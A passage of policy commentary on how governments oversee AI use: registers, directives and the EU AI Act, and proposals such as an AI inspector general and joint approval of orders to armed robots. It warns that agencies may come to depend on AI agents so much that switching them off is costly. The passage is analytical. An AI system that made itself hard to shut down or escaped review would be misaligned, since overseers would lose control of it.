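The public-sector measures that Peterson cites as already adopted mostly cover assessment, records and review. Canada has a directive on automated decisions, Britain has a standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms, and the Dutch government publishes a register of its algorithms. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and is phasing in its duties over several years. According to Rozenshtein, the Pentagon has detailed procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons.

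A widow can learn from these measures that software handles her pension, which she may need to know before she can challenge a decision. But a register entry doesn't restore her payment or stop an official from trying 20 versions of an order. The inspector general for AI and joint approval of orders to armed robots were still proposals in 2025, when Rozenshtein and Forethought wrote about them.

Peterson expects protections to lag, because AI saves money quickly while independent reviewers need new laws, staff and funding. Governments often create such protections only after a scandal. By then an agency may depend on its agents to pay people, and switching the agents off would stop lawful payments as well as unlawful ones.
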